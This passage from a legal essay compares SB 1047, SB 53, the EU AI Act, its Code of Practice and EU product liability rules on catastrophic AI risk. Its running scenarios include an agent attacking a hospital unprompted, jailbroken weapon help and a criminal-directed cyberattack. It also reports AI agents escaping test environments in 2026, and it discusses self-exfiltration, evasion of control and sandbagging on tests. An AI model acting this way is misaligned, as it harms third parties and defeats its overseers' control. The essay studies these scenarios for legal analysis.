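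In all three test cases, the order might have given the government some warning if the developer had run the relevant tests. But its reporting duties did not forbid the release of a dangerous model or give victims a claim. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

California's legislature tried to go further with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers who were careless about similar risks. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) explains that the legislature adapted the bill's computing thresholds from Biden's order. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced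 the bill, both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What counted as critical harm

The main term in SB 1047 was "critical harm", which meant any of four kinds of harm that a covered model caused or "materially enabled".

The weapons limb covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties. The bill did not specify how many casualties were required. Sixty deaths would probably be enough, but a developer could dispute that. The $1.2 billion of property damage in the weapon-help case would not resolve that dispute, because this limb had no financial threshold.

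The cyberattack part of the definition covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. It applied to "a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," such an attack. This wording applied whether or not a person had asked for the attack, so an attack on California's power grid that caused that much harm would count either way.

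The conduct limb, which had the same thresholds, came closest to a definition of misalignment. It covered a model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Comparing the model with a human avoided the problem that a model has no guilty mind in law. A June draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed, referred to a human "with the requisite mental state". Legislators dropped those words from the final text, probably without meaning to change the result. But without them, a developer could argue that its model had made an honest mistake and that a human who made the same mistake would have committed no crime, so the distinction between mistakes and misalignment could matter in court.

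A catch-all clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity. In a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) called the clause vague and asked the legislature to delete it, but the legislature kept it.

| Limb of "critical harm" | Directed attack | Undirected attack | Weapon help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No | No | Yes, if 60 deaths are "mass casualties" |
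| Cyberattack | Yes, if the target is critical infrastructure | Yes, if the target is critical infrastructure | No |
| Conduct | Doubtful, because the attacker supervises | Yes | Doubtful, because the attacker directs the work |
| Catch-all | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The doubtful entries arise because the bill did not say whose supervision counted. If the attacker's supervision counted, an attack by a criminal who watched the model closely would fall outside the conduct limb. If the target were a large private company that was not critical infrastructure, an attack the model carried out without direction would still be a critical harm under that limb, but an attack the criminal directed might depend on the catch-all. On a literal reading, SB 1047 therefore covered harm from a misaligned model slightly better than harm from a model that a criminal closely supervised.

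The bill excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. This exclusion was a rough test of uplift, and it mattered mainly for help with weapons because it covered information, not actions. A developer could rely on it if the model had repeated a textbook, but would have a weaker case if the model had collected scattered findings and corrected the attacker's errors, because an ordinary person could not easily get that help elsewhere.

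The exclusion could also produce odd results. It would not apply if the information was out of an ordinary person's reach, even if the attacker was an expert who needed little help from the model. A developer also could not invoke it by showing that a rival's frontier model would have given the same answer, because other covered models did not count as alternative sources, though smaller models below the bill's thresholds apparently did.

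### What developers had to do

A developer was liable for a critical harm only if it had broken one of the bill's rules. The most important rule required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) complained that the definition was open-ended because it specified only that full or practical certainty was not necessary. The final standard was essentially negligence, though more detailed than the common law's, and it applied to both misuse and misalignment.

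Under SB 1047, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The last would have given developers some reason to look for dangers, which ordinary liability may discourage. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would therefore have had to examine the decision to release, which Weil doubts courts would do under ordinary negligence.

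Only the state's attorney general could sue for violations of these duties, though victims kept their existing rights in tort. The civil penalty for a first violation was at most 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to at most 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, less than one percent of the property damage in any of the test cases. The attorney general could also seek compensation, punitive damages and court orders.

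Penalties required a violation that "causes" death, injury or loss of property, or that creates an imminent threat to public safety. The definition of critical harm included the words "materially enabled", but this clause did not, so the dispute about superseding causes might have come up again in the two misuse cases.

#### Safeguards and modified copies

Several of the bill's duties addressed misuse. Before training a model, a developer had to have reasonable security against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. Its testing had to account for the possible effects of later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards", so it was not enough to show that the model refused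 dangerous requests at release.

The bill also made the original developer responsible for some modified copies, called "covered model derivatives". If another company spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning (further training on new data), it became the developer of a new model and took over the duties. Below the computing threshold, the original developer remained responsible.

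The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee estimated that those examples would contain about 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data.

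Under an amendment in the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded copies whose safeguards someone had stripped for a few hundred dollars, which is the main danger of publishing weights. The exclusion may have been a drafting slip, or it may have been deliberate, since Kohler reports that Wiener presented the threshold as a concession to open-source developers. Even if it was deliberate, the attorney general could have argued that the original model had materially enabled the harm and that its developer should have tested for cheap modifications.

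#### Shutdown and incident reports

The duties most relevant to misalignment concerned shutting down a model that misbehaves. Before training, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of every copy of the model under its control. The developer had to describe in its safety protocol when it would do this, and had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. This would help in the undirected attack if the agent was running on the developer's computers and someone noticed the attack in time, but not if the agent had copied itself somewhere outside the developer's control. The bill partly covered this gap by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the models of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

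Developers also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill listed four types, all of which had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm:

- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
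- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

Among the reportable incidents, autonomous behaviour and escape belong to misalignment, and most of the others to misuse. A jailbreak could count as a failure of controls, but only if the failure was "critical". The undirected attack would have been reportable as soon as the developer learned of it, and the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 probably would have been too. An incident was reportable even if no one had died, whereas California later limited some categories in SB 53 to incidents that cause actual harm, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. Anthropic wanted the reporting deadline to be 15 days instead of 72 hours, because a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

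Developers also had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to the model. This duty would have been useful in both scenarios because it might have helped investigators work out whether an agent had followed its user's orders.

### The dispute over other people's misuse

Opponents of the bill focused on liability for misuse. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in a 2024 *Fortune* commentary that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that the bill would punish them for other people's misuse. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all support the open development of AI, compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

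Anthropic agreed that a court should not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack, since the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But it argued that an AI developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of its model and take reasonable measures against them, because the developer can train the model to refuse destructive work. The word processor comparison fails for the same reason, at least for a model that the developer runs on its own computers.

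The objection is stronger for models with published weights. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that developers of open-source models cannot track changes to them or ensure that an off switch works. Jon Askonas, whom the Chamber of Progress quotes in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, feared "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, predicted in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that developers would stop releasing open models in response. Many small companies depend on those models.

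Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted that open models were different but drew the opposite conclusion. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), he pointed to an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but nobody could recall the model. Bengio argued that because nobody can control an open model after release, it should be examined more carefully beforehand. His argument is the better one when the potential harm is catastrophic, but it means that some models might never become open, which Li and Lofgren were right to count as a drawback.

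Part of the dispute was over wording that later changed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said that the shutdown duty applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer still controlled it. Wiener denied this, but the firm's claim had some basis in the draft, which exempted models outside the developer's control only if they were derivatives. The final text exempted all models outside the developer's control. By then, fear of a "kill switch" in open software was one of the best-known objections to the bill.

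Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws can punish the attacker in the two misuse cases, but they do not require developers to take precautions. They are also of little use in the case where nobody directed the attack.

### Was loss of control hypothetical?

Lofgren's other main objection was that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected proven ones such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and no standard tests that a developer could use to determine whether its model was dangerous. In a letter quoted by The Nation (2024), she and other members of Congress complained of both "extreme misuse scenarios" and existential risks,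 evidently considering neither urgent.

In his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) defended the bill almost entirely as a measure against misuse. He said it addressed tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on the electric grid or the banks, and did not focus on "Terminator" risks. He added that other California bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination, and that waiting for settled testing standards would mean never passing a law.

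This was good politics but an incomplete description of the bill. The conduct limb, the shutdown duty and the reports of autonomous behaviour make most sense as protection against a model that does things nobody asked it to do. In June, the Assembly committee had described the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". Anthropic's July letter also listed destructive autonomous action separately from misuse. Wiener avoided an argument about science fiction by playing down the bill's provisions on misalignment, but this left them with little public defence.

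In August, after the legislature had adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, the company wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). It expected the potential for serious misuse to emerge within perhaps one to three years. OpenAI's report on biological threats came in June 2026, within that period.

### The veto

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and allowed that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

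That criticism is strongest for help with making weapons, since a model trained on biological data might be dangerous well below 10^26 operations. Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for such models, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. That was a reason to extend the bill rather than veto it, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom's real reason for the veto was that the bill covered too little.

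Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system and ignored whether the system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Those criteria suit a model that screens job applicants or medical records, but a law that regulated only high-risk deployments might miss both test cases. The model that helps with a biological weapon could be an ordinary chatbot, and the agent in the undirected attack could have been doing routine office work.

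The message called for a framework based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and for "severe consequences for bad actors". It did not say whether a developer should share responsibility when a bad actor jailbreaks its model, or who should be responsible for harm that involves no bad actor.

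## European Union law, from the AI Act to the powers of August 2026

The European Union had a law on large-scale AI risk before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and its rules took effect in stages. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but the chapter that matters for catastrophes places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". That chapter sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

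Article 3 of the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which includes products that other companies build on a model.

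This wording avoids SB 1047's difficulty over how many deaths make "mass casualties", but it could cause another dispute. A developer could argue that 60 deaths in one city have no significant impact on the Union market. The wording is better read as referring to the risk than to a single event, because if one person can jailbreak a model and kill 60 people with its help, every product built on that model has the same weakness.

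The requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models also works as a rough test of uplift, because it excludes help that an older model could have given. SB 1047's exclusion for public information would have worked in much the same way.

What counts as "most advanced" changes as models improve, so a model could stop meeting the definition without becoming any safer. Article 51 partly prevents this by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can change this threshold. It can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, which partly answers Newsom's objection that size is a poor guide to danger. But the rules cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised biological model could fall outside them.

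Recital 110 of the Act's preamble covers both misuse and misalignment, referring to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions cyberattacks, help with weapons, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves, and it lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence risk. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the binding articles, so a developer could hardly argue that systemic risk includes only misuse or only misalignment.

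Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, its release or its use
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

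These duties apply whatever a user intended, and all but the reporting duty apply even if nothing has gone wrong. Because the duties are very general, the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying with the AI Act.

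The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must always assess four "specified" risks and must also look for others, according to a guide by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging | Mainly misuse |
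| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Mainly misalignment |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the search for weaknesses | Mainly misuse |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | Either |

The threshold for loss of control is much lower here than in Bengio and colleagues' definition. If an agent attacks a company unasked, nobody is reliably directing it, even if an engineer can easily switch it off. A signatory therefore has to assess the risk of such behaviour.

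The procedure is the same for all four risks. The provider first writes scenarios of how the harm could happen (ALLAI, 2025). It then gathers evidence from the research literature and from tests of the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance, usually capability levels that the model must not have reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. After release, it must keep watching for signs that its assessment was wrong.

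To assess weapons risks, the provider mainly looks at what the model can do and whether an attacker could get it to do so. To assess loss of control, the provider must also consider the model's propensities, which the chapter says include misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and "lawlessness". Testers must try to bring out the abilities that a realistic attacker could, and must guard against a model that performs badly on purpose because it has detected the test.

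Safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and hostile retraining well enough for the way the company releases the model. This standard is demanding for anyone who publishes a model's weights, and it covers the cheaply retrained copies that SB 1047's final text may have excluded.

The scheme's weak point is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge them, but it has to argue that they are inadequate, and the Code sets no numerical threshold it can cite.

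### Reporting deadlines

The chapter turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods, which begin when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights | 5 days |
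| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Reasonable suspicion is enough to start the reporting period. While the incident continues, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

"(Self-)exfiltration" covers both a thief stealing the weights and a model copying them out itself, so the company has five days in either case and need not first find out which happened. The chapter's security rules similarly treat a model that might steal its own weights as an insider threat, alongside disloyal employees, and call for sandboxes (closed test environments) to contain it.

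The Act's own definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of fundamental rights. A model that copies itself to an outside server and then does nothing has caused none of these, so a company that never signed the Code could argue that it had nothing to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which it did, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

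According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reduce the incentive that liability gives companies to hide problems, though a victim's lawyer can still ask the company for the same facts.

### The three test cases under the Act

Suppose that each disaster happens in the Union, and that the developer sells the model there and has signed the Code.

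| | Directed attack | Undirected attack | Weapon help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the developer had to assess | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Weapons |
| First report | 2 days if critical infrastructure suffers irreversible disruption, otherwise 5 | 2 days if critical infrastructure suffers irreversible disruption, otherwise 5 | 10 days |

The rules cover all three cases, which neither SB 1047's conduct limb nor ordinary product liability clearly does. The cyber offence category fits the undirected attack less well than the loss of control category does, because the chapter describes cyber offence in terms of "enabling" attacks and malicious actors. A developer that tested its model's hacking skills but not whether the model might use them unprompted would have done only part of the required assessment.

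The attacker's crime also matters much less under the Act than it does in tort. The Commission has to show that the developer's assessment, safeguards or reports fell short, but it does not have to prove that the failure caused any of the 60 deaths. A developer that did everything the Act requires has not broken it merely because someone found a new jailbreak.

Reporting will be slowest in the case where a model helps someone make a weapon. If an agent attacks a hospital, the developer can find the attack in its own records, but a conversation about biology may look unremarkable until the police trace the attacker months later. If the attacker ran the model from downloaded weights, the developer may never find out.

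### The Commission's new powers

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market on that date. The Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

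The Commission can first demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can obtain access to the model and evaluate it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require safeguards. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This would work for a model that runs on the developer's computers, but not for one whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a regulation amending the Act in July 2026 left this sequence of powers in place.

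Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. For a company with €50 billion in sales, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. SB 1047, by contrast, tied its penalties to the cost of training the model. The Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently failed to comply, but it does not have to show that the model or its user had a guilty mind.

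The European Commission says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It may also lack the staff to do much more than hold these dialogues. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

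The first test came soon, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as Constantin (2026) relates in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October, without naming the companies, that the Office's first requests concerned security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

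On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any organisation based in the Union. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines.

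### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and under Article 2(8) the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. According to Recital 25, this exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Several lawyers have therefore concluded that the Commission cannot act on the escapes.

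The first of three possible replies is that Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but a court would have to read those words very broadly to cover an accident. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a simulated environment, to gather data. An agent that breaks into a real company is outside a simulated environment, but nobody at either company set up a trial on the victims' computers.

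A more promising reply is that a company may have released a model, in the legal sense, by using it internally. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face, and argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support, because its exception for models used purely for a company's own internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, similarly reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the Act would not cover a model during its first tests, but would once the company's engineers relied on it for their daily work.

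Apollo Research concedes that the position of general-purpose models under the Act is uncertain. The Act's definition of such a model excludes those used for research or prototyping before they are placed on the EU market. It is not clear that an American company has placed a model on that market if its staff use it only in California.

The remaining reply is that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI or Anthropic might answer that "development" refers to further development of models already on sale. That answer is plausible if the model that escaped was brand new, but it wouldn't help them if the model was already available to customers.

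The exemption therefore matters far more for misalignment than for misuse. A misaligned model can harm someone before its release, but outsiders usually cannot jailbreak a model until it has been released and the Act applies. Unless the Commission's broader reading prevails, the Act is weakest when developers know least about how a new model behaves. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so the question may take years to settle.

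### Who pays the victims

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to help them. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue under each country's negligence law. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. This would have made factual causation easier to prove in both scenarios. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

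The other became the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so a model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless its developer substantially modifies it. This will not matter for long, because developers replace their leading models often.

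Under the new directive, a software manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took every care, and it cannot exclude that liability by contract. Only human beings can claim, although an insurer that has compensated someone may take over that person's claim. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private data, and damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes.

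In the test cases, the families of the 60 dead could sue, but a hospital or an electricity company could not. If most of the $1.2 billion of damage is to power stations and hospital equipment, the directive covers very little of it. The hospitals and electricity companies would have to rely on national negligence law, where the withdrawn directive would have helped them.

#### Defects and malfunctions

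A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's recitals refer to the expectations of the public at large, and a bystander is entitled to expect that office software will not attack a hospital. A court therefore need not ask about the buyer's expectations, as the American court did in the Oklahoma City case.

The families in the undirected attack have the strongest claim. A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage, a rule close to the one Ramakrishnan proposes for American courts. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimants show that this is likely but the case is too technically complex for them to prove it. The developer can rebut these presumptions. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product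 able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Developers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence does not cover a discoverable defect that nobody knew how to fix. It will therefore be of little use in claims over jailbreaks, which researchers have published for years, and of less and less use in claims over misaligned agents.

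#### Foreseeable misuse and other people's crimes

In the two misuse cases, the families must first persuade a court that a model is defective because someone can jailbreak it. The directive requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to a recital, includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The recital's examples are inattentive machine operators and children, and a court could well decide that mass murder by a terrorist is not the kind of misuse the drafters had in mind.

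The rules on security offer a better route to compensation. A court must consider safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, when judging whether a product is defective. Under Article 13, a court cannot reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of a person who exploits a product's security flaw. From the victims' point of view, a jailbreaker is also a third party, although the drafters were probably thinking of a burglar who hacks a smart lock rather than a customer who turns a product against strangers. If the model's safeguards were weaker than the public is entitled to expect, the families could recover all their damages from the developer, even if the attacker deserves most of the blame, whereas in some American states they would get only the developer's share.

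Article 13 applies when a defect and a third party have both caused the damage, so the developer can still argue that the attacker's act was a superseding cause and therefore the only one. National courts will have to decide how far the directive's presumptions counter that argument.

Claims over a model's help with weapons face a further difficulty, because information is not a product under the new Product Liability Directive. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the 1985 rules, the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A developer will argue that its model's answers are like that advice. Victims' families will reply that they are suing over software that failed to refuse a dangerous request, not over the accuracy of its answers. No court has yet decided which argument is right.

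A manufacturer is also not liable under the directive if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. People injured by a model that escaped from an internal test would therefore probably be unable to claim under the directive and would have to sue for negligence. The Commission may face the same obstacle under the Act.

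## State laws of 2025 and 2026 in California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group reported in June 2025, and on 29 September Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law made California the first state with a statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI. New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definitions in laws that take effect in January 2027.

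SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for dealing with "catastrophic risk", follow it, and report certain incidents. It is far milder than SB 1047, with no general duty of care, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no shutdown requirement. How much it achieves depends on what "catastrophic risk" covers.

### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk

The full text of SB 53, available in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with legislative findings that mention risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The legislature therefore had both misuse and misalignment in mind, but the operative definition uses neither word.

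A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons clause)
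- carries out a cyberattack, or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" (the conduct clause)
- evades the control of its developer or user (the evasion clause)

Deaths and serious injuries count together and must total more than 50, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. Property includes intangible property, which should cover stolen data or cryptocurrency, but a fall in share prices does not count.

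SB 53 does not define "incident", and the words "single incident" could affect misuse and misalignment differently. Suppose 20 unconnected criminals jailbreak the same model and each kills five people with its help. The model has contributed to 100 deaths, but no single incident comes near the threshold. If a flaw in training made thousands of copies of an agent misbehave on the same morning, a court could plausibly treat that as one incident.

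The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the legislature chose these three kinds of conduct because each used to require an expert. A search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. The expert group had recommended that lawmakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed.

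One of the exclusions follows the same reasoning. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public can already find elsewhere in a "substantially similar form", unless the other source is a foundation model, SB 53's term for a general-purpose model of any size. Under SB 1047, the test was whether an ordinary person could reasonably find the information. SB 53 drops that test, which helps developers because information in an obscure journal article now seems to count as public. But the risk from a usable plan that a model has assembled from scattered findings still counts, as it probably would have under SB 1047. A developer also cannot defend itself by showing that an older or smaller model would have given the same answer, a defense that SB 1047 apparently allowed.

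SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### Weapon help and the undirected attack

The weapon-help case falls under the weapons clause, even though a person jailbroke the model, wanted the deaths and released the weapon himself. The developer could still dispute whether the help was "expert-level", a term SB 53 does not define, and whether it contributed materially to the deaths.

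The undirected attack falls under the conduct clause because the model carried out a cyberattack that nobody supervised. A user who did not know about the attack was hardly overseeing it in any meaningful way, although the developer could argue that there was human oversight if the user was watching the lawful task.

The evasion clause might also apply to the undirected attack, but SB 53 doesn't define "evading" or "control". An agent that goes beyond its instructions has not necessarily evaded control, since its user may have been able to stop it by closing a window. The case that it evaded control would be much stronger if it hid the attack from the user or continued after the user told it to stop.

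Other misaligned behaviour could fall outside the conduct clause, because its short list of crimes omits manslaughter, arson and criminal damage. Suppose an electricity company lets an agent run a power station, and the agent disables a safety system to meet its output target, causing an explosion that kills 60 people. The agent had permission to use the controls, so its act is hard to describe as a "cyberattack". A human who did the same might be guilty only of manslaughter. Unless the agent had also evaded someone's control, this disaster would not count. SB 1047 would probably have covered it, because its equivalent clause included any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

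### The attack that a criminal supervises

The directed cyberattack does not clearly fit any of the three clauses, because it involved none of the listed kinds of weapon, a person supervised it, and the model did what its user wanted.

A court that disliked this result could try to avoid it in two ways. It could hold that oversight is "meaningful" only if the overseer is trying to prevent harm, so that a criminal's supervision does not count. It could also rely on SB 53's purposes, since the act requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with them, and the findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers. However, the conduct clause refers to "human" oversight without saying whose, whereas the evasion clause names the developer and the user, so the drafters could have named someone in the conduct clause too. The Assembly committee also emphasised that models can act with "minimal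 or no human prompting", which suggests that it saw autonomy as the new danger. But the committee observed that large cyberattacks used to need a skilled computer scientist, and a model that lets an amateur supervise such an attack is new as well.

The court could instead hold that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control, even though it obeys its user. The clause says "developer or user", so escaping one of them is enough. But in a jailbreak, a person gets around the safeguards and the model merely complies. Courts are also reluctant to read one clause so broadly that it makes another pointless, and if every jailbreak counted as evasion, the legislature would have had little reason to limit the conduct clause to unsupervised attacks.

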